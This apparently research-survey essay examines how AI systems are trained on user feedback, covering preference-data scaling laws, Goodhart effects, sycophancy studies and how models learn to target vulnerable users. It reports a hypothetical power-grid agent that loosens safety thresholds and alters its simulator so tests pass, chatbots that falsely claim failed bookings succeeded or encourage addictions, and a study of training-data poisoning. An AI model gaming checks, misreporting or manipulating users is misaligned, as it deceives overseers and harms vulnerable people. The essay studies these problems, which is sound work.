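Their theory reduces training to choosing from a pool of responses. Each response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer starts with a policy that ignores rewards, sees labels for M pairs of responses, and then picks a new policy within K nats of the old one. Aouad and colleagues prove that, however the developer uses the labels,

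gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The limit from K exists because very good responses are rare, and moving probability onto rare responses uses up divergence. Let x be a response's reward minus the average. Under the starting policy x is a normal draw, so for any positive number t the average of e^(tx) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality connects the two policies. For any quantity f,

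average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the old policy)

Setting f = tx turns this into t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right side equals σ√(2K). A gain of one standard deviation therefore takes at least 0.5 nats, a gain of two takes at least 2, and a gain of three takes at least 4.5.

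The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about responses outside the data, and choosing one of those responses gains nothing on average. The developer can't do better than to pick the best response in the data that is relevant to the prompt, and the data contain at most 2pM relevant responses on average.

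To bound the best of them, note that e^(t × the largest x) can't exceed the sum of e^(tx) over all of them. Adding 1 to the sum covers the option of gaining nothing. The average of the total is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logs and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

which is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

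This ceiling holds even when every label is accurate, because the labels cover only a limited number of responses. Noise affects how closely a developer can approach it. Aouad and colleagues show that one way to get close is to take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. As the set grows, each response is compared more often, so luck matters less and the loss from noisy labels shrinks toward zero. Covering √(2M) responses instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

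### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, had a model write 600 responses to each, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

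They fitted four formulas to the results. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for:

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

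"Reweighting" applies the exponential formula for the ideal trained policy directly to the test responses, instead of training a new policy. For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact labels. The fit was looser, but the improvement followed much the same curve. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern appears cleanly.

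The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it's almost a straight line when plotted against log M. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger reward models with exact labels, but couldn't distinguish between the two formulas for the smallest.

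The theory's fit is also a little surprising. Taken literally, the theory implies that labels are useful only for responses in the data, and none of the test responses were in it. The reward models must have generalized from other prompts. The theory represents generalization only through p, the overlap between the responses that suit different prompts, so the experiment supports the shape of the law more than the explanation behind it.

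### What a larger audience gains

If p is constant and not too small, the ceiling on the gain grows almost exactly as √(log M):

| Comparisons | log M | √(log M) | Compared with a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | −29% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 3.72 | – |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 4.55 | +22% |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 5.26 | +41% |

A product that collects three million side-by-side choices a day, which is plausible for ChatGPT, reaches one million in eight hours and one billion in eleven months. Between one million and one billion choices, the ceiling rises by 22%. Doubling it from its level at one million would take 10²⁴ choices.

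The 22% is approximate. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a typical prompt, the increase is about 38%, because the early data covers so little. If the gain follows log M, which the experiment doesn't rule out, the increase is 50%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so a real product's improvement may not rise in proportion to √(log M). But under all these formulas, the return on extra data falls steeply.

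The law also suggests how far a developer should let training move the policy. For a given amount of data, a larger divergence budget can bring improvement only up to log(pM), so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows in line with that quantity. A thousand times as much data justifies 6.9 more nats. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If that pattern held, raising the budget from 13.8 to 20.7 nats would allow only about 22% more steps.

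Developers can't copy these numbers as settings, because the law leaves out constant factors and a nat of divergence achieves less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. The experiment measured peak quality, not the divergence at which it occurred, so the rule for the budget rests mainly on theory.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar rule by another route. Their best value of n grows roughly as ε^(−2/3). If the squared error ε² falls in proportion to the number of comparisons, as it does in many statistical problems, a thousand times the data raises the best n by a factor of ten, which adds 2.3 nats. This is less than 6.9 nats because Huang and colleagues guard against the worst possible pattern of errors, while Aouad and colleagues ask what the best use of the labels could achieve. In both analyses, the safe budget grows with the logarithm of the data. A developer with a big audience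 can still exceed that budget, as Meta found with version 12 of its AI characters.

The effect of divergence beyond the budget depends on what the unrated responses are like. In the model Aouad and colleagues use, these responses are average and an ideal reward model scores them as average, so extra divergence has no effect. Real reward models sometimes score such responses far too high, and extra divergence then lowers quality.

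In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much harsher case, in which nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than leaving things alone. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid. Random actions by the agent would probably do little damage, but a very capable agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal could do a great deal. They prove that, under their conditions, a goal is safe for such an agent only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A comparison has two possible results and so provides at most one bit, which means that specifying a safe goal this way would take an impractically large number of comparisons. They find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

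### Where live feedback departs from the theory

The theory assumes that labels reflect the true reward apart from noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better response always has more than a 50% chance of winning, so enough comparisons will reveal it. If users consistently prefer the worse response, more comparisons make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer. The next section covers such errors, as well as rewards with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which can also change the result. Large preference datasets can fall short in practice too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training reward models on almost every popular open preference dataset, separately and all together, and none matched the one trained on its own curated mixture.

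Noise also has to be independent from one label to the next, so the number of people matters as well as the number of comparisons. Suppose a hundred people each judge 1,000 pairs, and stable personal habits account for 1% of the variation in their labels. The standard correction for grouped samples divides the 100,000 labels by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 9,100 independent labels. If 100,000 people had judged one pair each, the correction would not reduce the total.

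A second assumption is that the developer chooses the pairs in advance, without using earlier labels. A live product can do better by using earlier labels to choose later pairs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated a chatbot after every 64 comparisons and chose each comparison for how informative it would be. The chatbot wrote sixteen responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair, and the researchers collected a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. When the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." was informative, but comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have provided almost no information.

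With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels used this way would match a billion used in ordinary training. The projection goes far beyond their data, and they used another reward model to simulate the users. But if it's roughly right, a developer who chose questions carefully could learn as much as it otherwise would from an audience a thousand times larger. The method works only if the developer can decide which two responses a person compares, which it can't do when users simply give a thumbs-up to whatever the chatbot said.

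Collecting new comparisons on the latest version's responses also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a given distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β × d × log k to the final gold score. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds on small models with simulated labels. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, especially when they added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones. The improvement faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

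None of these experiments on overoptimization curves and scaling laws used people as the final judge. A gold model is a convenient substitute because it is consistent and can score millions of responses, but it has flaws, and a policy that gets a perfect score from it could still fail users. In the riddle from 2022, the gold model scored the answer about the pothole at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the things left to test.

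## When what users reward differs from what benefits them

Suppose a developer had unlimited feedback, so its reward model could predict the average rating of every possible response exactly. This would eliminate chance errors and the ceiling that grows with the square root of log M. If training on this model still made people worse off, it would be because users gave high ratings to responses that don't help them.

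When users reward something other than what benefits them, their feedback contains systematic error, which Aouad and colleagues left out of their analysis. Real users can prefer flattery over help, as many did when OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### A model of quality and appeal

The effect of more feedback on such a gap is easiest to see in a small invented model. Say users respond to two things in an answer. Quality, V, is whatever helps them, such as correct facts. Appeal, B, is whatever makes an answer pleasant to receive without helping, such as praise for a bad idea. Then

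signal = V + B + noise

user benefit = V − c × B

where c is the harm done by one unit of appeal. If c is zero, flattery is harmless. If c is 2, an answer that gains one point by flattering does two points of damage.

Assume that quality, appeal and noise are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer keeps the answers with the highest signals. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the kept signals lie above the average. Picking the best of 27 answers gives an intensity of about 2. The average benefit then changes by

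i × (var(V) − c × var(B)) / standard deviation of the signal

The bracket is the covariance between signal and benefit. Quality raises both, so it adds var(V). Each unit of appeal raises the signal by one unit and lowers benefit by c units, so appeal subtracts c × var(B). Noise doesn't change the bracket, but it weakens the effect by increasing the standard deviation in the denominator.

Let quality have a standard deviation of 1, appeal 0.8, and noise a variance of 8.36, so that the signal's variance is 10. A hundred times as much feedback on each answer cuts the noise variance to 0.0836. With an intensity of 2, the averages move as follows:

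| | Original feedback | 100 times the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.63 | +1.52 |
| Appeal | +0.40 | +0.97 |
| Benefit if c = 1 | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| Benefit if c = 2 | −0.18 | −0.43 |

The extra feedback more than doubles every number and changes none of the signs. It makes the developer better at finding answers that people like, which helps users when c is 1 and harms them when c is 2. The effect switches from help to harm when c passes var(V)/var(B), which is about 1.56 here. Above that value, noise limits the harm. Increasing feedback beyond the first hundredfold would change little, since removing the noise completely would only take the last two rows to +0.56 and −0.44.

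A developer couldn't tell from the ratings which of the two situations it was in. With the larger dataset, quality and appeal together rise by 2.50 points whatever the value of c, and the ratings contain no other information about c.

Whether selection helps or harms users also depends on how much appeal varies among the candidates. If the developer first removed the most flattering answers, cutting the standard deviation of appeal from 0.8 to 0.6, the dividing line would rise to 2.8, and selection would help users even with c at 2. Training that produces new kinds of flattery increases the variation in appeal and could make a useful signal harmful.

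### When stronger selection reverses the effect

In this model, doubling the selection intensity doubles the change in benefit, so benefit never rises and then falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the general case of a normally distributed goal and error that may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores raises the goal without limit, but the correlation between score and goal approaches zero among the very top scorers. They call this a benign Goodhart effect. The condition that the goal varies more than the error is sufficient but not necessary, since benefit also rises in the example with c at 1, which doesn't meet it.

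The other names for these outcomes come partly from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the strong case more strictly, requiring that selection drive the goal toward its lowest possible value. The example with c at 2 meets this stricter definition because benefit in that model has no lower limit and keeps falling.

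Optimization pressure can help at first and hurt later only if something in the normal model changes. One candidate is the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy in KL divergence.

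Their construction makes a tiny fraction of responses extreme and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 100,000 then occur once in 10¹⁵ responses. Now let the policy produce them once in 10,000. The average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is

0.0001 × log(0.0001/10⁻¹⁵) − 0.0001 = 0.0024 nats

If the error were normally distributed, the bound from the previous section, σ√(2K), means that a divergence of 0.0024 nats could produce a gain of at most 0.07 standard deviations. With the heavy tail, the reward is very high, but 99.99% of users get the same answers as before and the benefit to users barely changes. A penalty on KL divergence wouldn't stop this because the divergence is so small.

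Choosing every response that scores above a high threshold leads to a similar result. If the error is independent of benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average benefit of the chosen responses eventually falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises, because an enormous score is much more likely to come from a very large error than from an unusually good response. If the error is independent but light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that benefit can instead grow without limit as the penalty on divergence weakens.

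The outcome can be worse when error and benefit are linked. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly where the benefit is low. When the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling the score threshold cuts the average benefit to about a quarter. In this example, the benefit falls faster when the error distribution has a lighter tail, so a heavier tail doesn't always mean more danger.

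Whether real rewards have heavy tails depends on what the developer measures. A thumbs-up is either given or not, so no single one can be extreme. Minutes of use and money spent have no obvious upper limit, and a few users may account for much of both. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, so a developer could cap the minutes it counts. They also warn that a cap can misrepresent the goal when real value is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks.

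The researchers tested two public reward models and found mostly light tails. In one test, the scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the chat model was very unlikely to write the best one. Getting it to produce that string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

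Light-tailed errors should have prevented overoptimization if they were also independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent. Their paper gives an example of how little dependence is enough to cause overoptimization. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a standard deviation of 2 for middling responses (within one point of average) and is zero for all others. Among the top 37% of scores, quality averages about 0.74. Among the top 2%, it averages about 0.32, because most of the very high scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors. Stricter selection lowers quality here because the reward model is less reliable on some answers than on others, even though it isn't biased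 toward bad ones.

### Trading away what nobody measures

Benefit can also rise and then fall because the qualities that a developer measures compete with those it doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so improving one of these eventually worsens another. The designer optimizes the feed for only the first two because the others are hard to quantify. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly.

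An example with two qualities shows why. Let x be the measured quality and y the unmeasured one, with total value x + y, and suppose the product can reach any combination for which x² + y² is at most 100. It starts at x = 2 and y = 9.8, for a total of 11.8. Raising x lowers y only slightly at first, and the total peaks at 14.1 when both equal 7.1. By x = 9, y has fallen to 4.4, and at x = 10 it is zero. The total is then 10, lower than at the start, even though the measured quality improved at every step. More precise feedback on x would only help the developer reach that end point more reliably.

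Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is typical of their model. If optimization converges, every quality left out of the measure ends at its minimum. Low enough minimums will push overall value below any given level, provided that no possible state combines decent overall value with an endlessly extreme amount of one quality. One remedy they find is to revise the measure regularly according to what has become scarce, but someone has to notice the scarcity first, and feedback about x won't reveal it.

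Marklund and colleagues argue that a small gap between reward and benefit becomes dangerous with very capable agents, because these agents choose from a much larger set of outcomes. In their power-grid example, the designer rewards a coding agent for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The grid scores better than ever on both measures, but a catastrophic blackout has become more likely.

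Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information in a safe goal as a ratio:

bits required ≥ D / p

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. It appears in the denominator because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the goal has to identify roughly 1/p alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to include millions or billions of outcomes. At one bit per comparison, a product that collected three million comparisons a day would need more than 7,000 years to gather one terabyte.

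The estimate may be far too high. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or only about those in the same cluster. Human preferences have more structure than that, and language models learn a lot about them from ordinary text. A chatbot also has less scope to cause a disaster than a system that controls a power grid.

Their Goldilocks' Law, the finding that a suitably limited agent can still be valuable, holds however little information the goal contains. For any amount of information, there is some goal and some limited optimization pressure that together improve on the starting point. A developer can't use the theorem to find the right amount of pressure, or to check whether their own goal is one that allows this improvement.

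### How people rate answers that flatter them

Experiments on sycophancy give some idea of how large the gap is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

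Participants in the live chats rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the less flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. In one of the imagined disputes, changing the tone from machine-like to warm made no significant difference to these judgments, which suggests that the agreement mattered more than the friendliness.

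These results are good evidence that appeal exists and can do harm, but they don't determine c. On seven-point scales, the live chats raised rated quality by 0.46 and lowered willingness to repair by 0.49. If a point on each scale mattered equally, the harm would roughly equal the gain in ratings, but nobody knows how much a point on one scale is worth relative to the other. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, in which case reassurance did them no harm. And the comparison was between approving and disapproving chatbots, with no neutral one.

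In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one with no special instructions, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two with mild and strong instructions to be sycophantic. All four did about equally well on general knowledge. The researchers then asked questions that invite common misconceptions and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

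In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version scored 4.41 and 4.26. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect.

If that pattern holds more widely, ratings would do little to make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, but a developer who made it more candid would get lower ratings. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery, which training can amplify a great deal. The accuracy tests and the ratings also came from different tasks, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a right one. Participants may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed, which would be easier to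 fix than a dislike of disagreement itself.

The gap also depends on the task. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so sycophancy did no detectable harm on that task. How a developer collects and uses judgments may matter as much as what users like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Choosing from more responses did not change the rate of harmful ones much, even though real users had given such conversations above-average ratings.

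### Whether slower feedback closes the gap

One reply is that developers should wait before judging whether a response helped. Flattery may feel good at first, but people who get bad advice eventually find out, stop trusting the chatbot and leave. Return visits, or ratings collected a month later, should therefore reflect benefit better than an immediate thumbs-up.

The reply has more force than it may seem to, because slower feedback doesn't need to be perfect. In the two-part model, let h be the share of appeal that still counts in people's favor after time has passed. The bracket becomes

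var(V) − c × h × var(B)

With c at 2, the sign turns positive once h falls below 0.78, so selection helps users instead of hurting them if half the appeal wears off. Even if only a tenth as many people answer the later survey, selecting on it raises benefit by 0.08, whereas selecting on the immediate signal lowers it by 0.18. With a hundred times the audience, the changes are +0.51 and −0.43. A large audience helps here because it makes a rare and noisy signal precise enough to use.

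So a lot depends on whether the appeal wears off. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

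Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful throughout, and they felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, but they felt only 0.13 points more understood by humans than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

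A developer that surveyed these users after three weeks would have picked the sycophantic version. The harm was small and affected how people felt about their friends, which a product's logs don't record. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to come back on a schedule, so they didn't measure retention, and three weeks may be too short for disappointment to set in. Still, sycophancy increased people's stated intention to return by 13% in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and daily return visits also rose in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update.

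When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging style more often said it gave the most objective advice. Choosing after trying all three is a kind of informed choice, and a small majority still preferred the sycophantic style.

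Hindsight improves users' feedback more when they discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which users had already acted on Claude's responses. In one group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it immediately. Conversations of this type received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe false claims, such as elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief. Conversations in which users adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

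In terms of the model, h is small for a message that backfires and may be 1 or higher for a false belief that the user never questions. Waiting longer helps with the first problem. For the second, it mostly gives the belief more time to settle. (The researchers could identify regret only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they will have missed people who regretted something later and told nobody.)

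A developer can also check the sign directly by measuring benefit on a sample of responses and seeing whether it rises or falls with the feedback signal. In the example with c at 2, the correlation between the noisy signal and benefit is −0.05, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,600 responses. With the cleaner signal, the correlation is −0.11, and about 600 responses would be enough. A popular product collects far more feedback than that, and a company with a modest audience could collect enough too. Measuring benefit is the hard part. Experts can verify a fact or test a piece of code, but it may take years to learn whether advice about a marriage was good, and the chatbot's developer will probably never find out.

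## How behavior aimed at small groups of users is learned

The same reassuring answer can be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with delusions or an addiction. The two-part model left out this difference because it used a single number for the harm flattery does to everyone. If few people are at risk, the harm will barely change the developer's overall figures. An AI model that can infer who those people are can also learn to treat them differently.

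### What an average conceals

Suppose a group of users sends one in every 10,000 messages a chatbot receives. A new version of the chatbot gives harmful answers to all of those messages, while the old version gave none. The overall share of harmful answers rises by 0.01 percentage points. If the new version is also slightly more pleasant for everyone else, it will win an A/B test.

An average over all users can hide how a behavior protects a small group, as well as how it harms one. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, so a test of user preference would have given no reason to launch them.

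A contextual bandit can send different groups of users to different versions of a model, and training can teach a single model to treat those groups differently. The formula for the ideal trained policy applies to each prompt separately and doesn't include a group's share of traffic. If the prompt reveals that the user belongs to a group, and the reward model has learned which answers that group rewards, training changes the answers as much when the group is one in 10,000 users as when it is half of them.

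Usually the model can only guess. Let q be the probability that a user belongs to the group, given everything in the conversation. Flattery earns a extra points of reward from members and loses b points with everyone else. On average it pays when

q > b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the model has to be more than 50% sure that a user belongs to the group. For a group that makes up 2% of users, this requires a cue that is more than 49 times as common among members as among other people. For a group of one in 10,000, the cue has to be about 10,000 times as common. Four independent cues, each ten times as common among members, would be just enough, and a long conversation or a stored profile could supply them.

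Reward models can also treat groups differently by accident. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports the scores that reward models gave to identical replies when only the description of the user changed. One model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest scores for the same description. A developer choosing between these models would also be choosing how to treat such users, probably without knowing it.

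### When there is enough feedback to learn from

A group of one message in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users rate 0.1% of messages, and the group rates as often as everyone else, the feedback arrives at these rates:

| | 1 million messages a day | 1 billion messages a day |
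|---|---|---|
| Messages from the group | 100 a day | 100,000 a day |
| Ratings from the group | one every ten days | 100 a day |
| Time to collect 180 ratings | about five years | less than two days |

The last row shows roughly how long it would take to learn a strong preference. If members give a thumbs-up to 70% of flattering answers and 50% of plain ones, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 90 ratings of each type of answer. The smaller service would replace its model many times before collecting that many ratings, while the larger one could learn the preference within a single round of training.

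Scale therefore acts like a threshold. Until a service is large enough, its reward model has almost no data about the group and will treat members much like other users who write similar messages. Once the model has enough data to learn what the group in particular rewards, more adds little. The threshold is gradual and depends on the signal. If half of all messages produced some usable behavior, such as a reply within ten minutes, the smaller service would get 50 observations a day from the group.

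Research on deliberately planted behavior also suggests that the absolute number of examples matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a model learned to respond differently to a particular cue depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not on their share of the training data. Ratings from real users are much less consistent than those examples, so a model would probably need more ratings than planted examples to learn such a behavior.

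### Training on simulated vulnerable users

The main experiment on targeting is an early one, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which rated its messages from 1 to 10. In most runs, the researchers collected 160 conversations per setting, treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process with the updated version.

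The experiments used four kinds of setting. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted encouragement to continue. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

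At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging addictions, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. A profile described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

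Standard tests barely detected the change. Two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often gave similar scores before and after training, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, the differences disappeared. The tests didn't contain the profiles that set off the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues also tried safeguards during training, but these only partly worked.

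The selection of training examples may partly explain why such a small group had so much influence. A group making up 2% of users would supply about three of 160 conversations. If all three received top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten chosen as positive examples. Training on a random sample of ratings would give the group much less weight.

### How recognizable the group has to be

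A profile that calls someone gullible may make the problem too easy, so Williams and colleagues tested this with an even mix of vulnerable and other users. When they removed the profile but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behavior faster. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. With subtle hints, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so after two. When the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to behave harmfully toward users who liked red.

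In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. If vulnerable users were only 2% of all users, the same cues would identify them much less reliably, because most people showing those cues would belong to the other 98%.

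Larger models may be better at using subtle cues. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three adapted versions of the settings, again with an even mix of users. They measured how much more harmful each model's answers were to vulnerable users than to the rest. This gap shrank with model size in the therapy setting, where the user's vulnerability was explicit (rank correlation −0.84). It grew with model size in the advice and political settings, where models had to infer vulnerability from how people wrote (0.81 and 0.72).

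To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm, but the correlation approached the therapy result only after they also stated the vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Safety training also mattered, since two models with about 7 billion parameters and no such training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. However, all eleven models are small and old by today's standards, and the researchers rewrote some messages to make the two groups easier to distinguish.

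When a model can't tell which users belong to the group, it shows some of the behavior to everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to please simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had already judged who was at fault.

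For every ten percentage points added to the share of validation seekers, the model sided with three to four percentage points more of the posters who were at fault. It distinguished them from blameless posters as well as before, but was more likely to side with any poster. The rate at which it sided with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13-point rise when they didn't ask.

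The result changed when the researchers stated each user's goal during training. The model then sided with validation seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with other users than the original model had been. Standard sycophancy tests again showed little change.

These results imply that a group's size matters much more when its goal is hidden than when the group is recognizable. If the trend for hidden goals continued down to small groups, a group making up 2% of users would make the model side with fewer than one extra at-fault poster in a hundred, and a group of one in 10,000 would have no noticeable effect. A recognizable group of any size could receive strongly different treatment if it left enough feedback.

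### What simulated and real users show

All three experiments used language models to simulate users, and these are imperfect substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found a large gap between simulated and real behavior. The experiments therefore can't show how often real people would reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues reply that targeting requires only a small minority of users to reward them, which is plausible given how people rate flattery.

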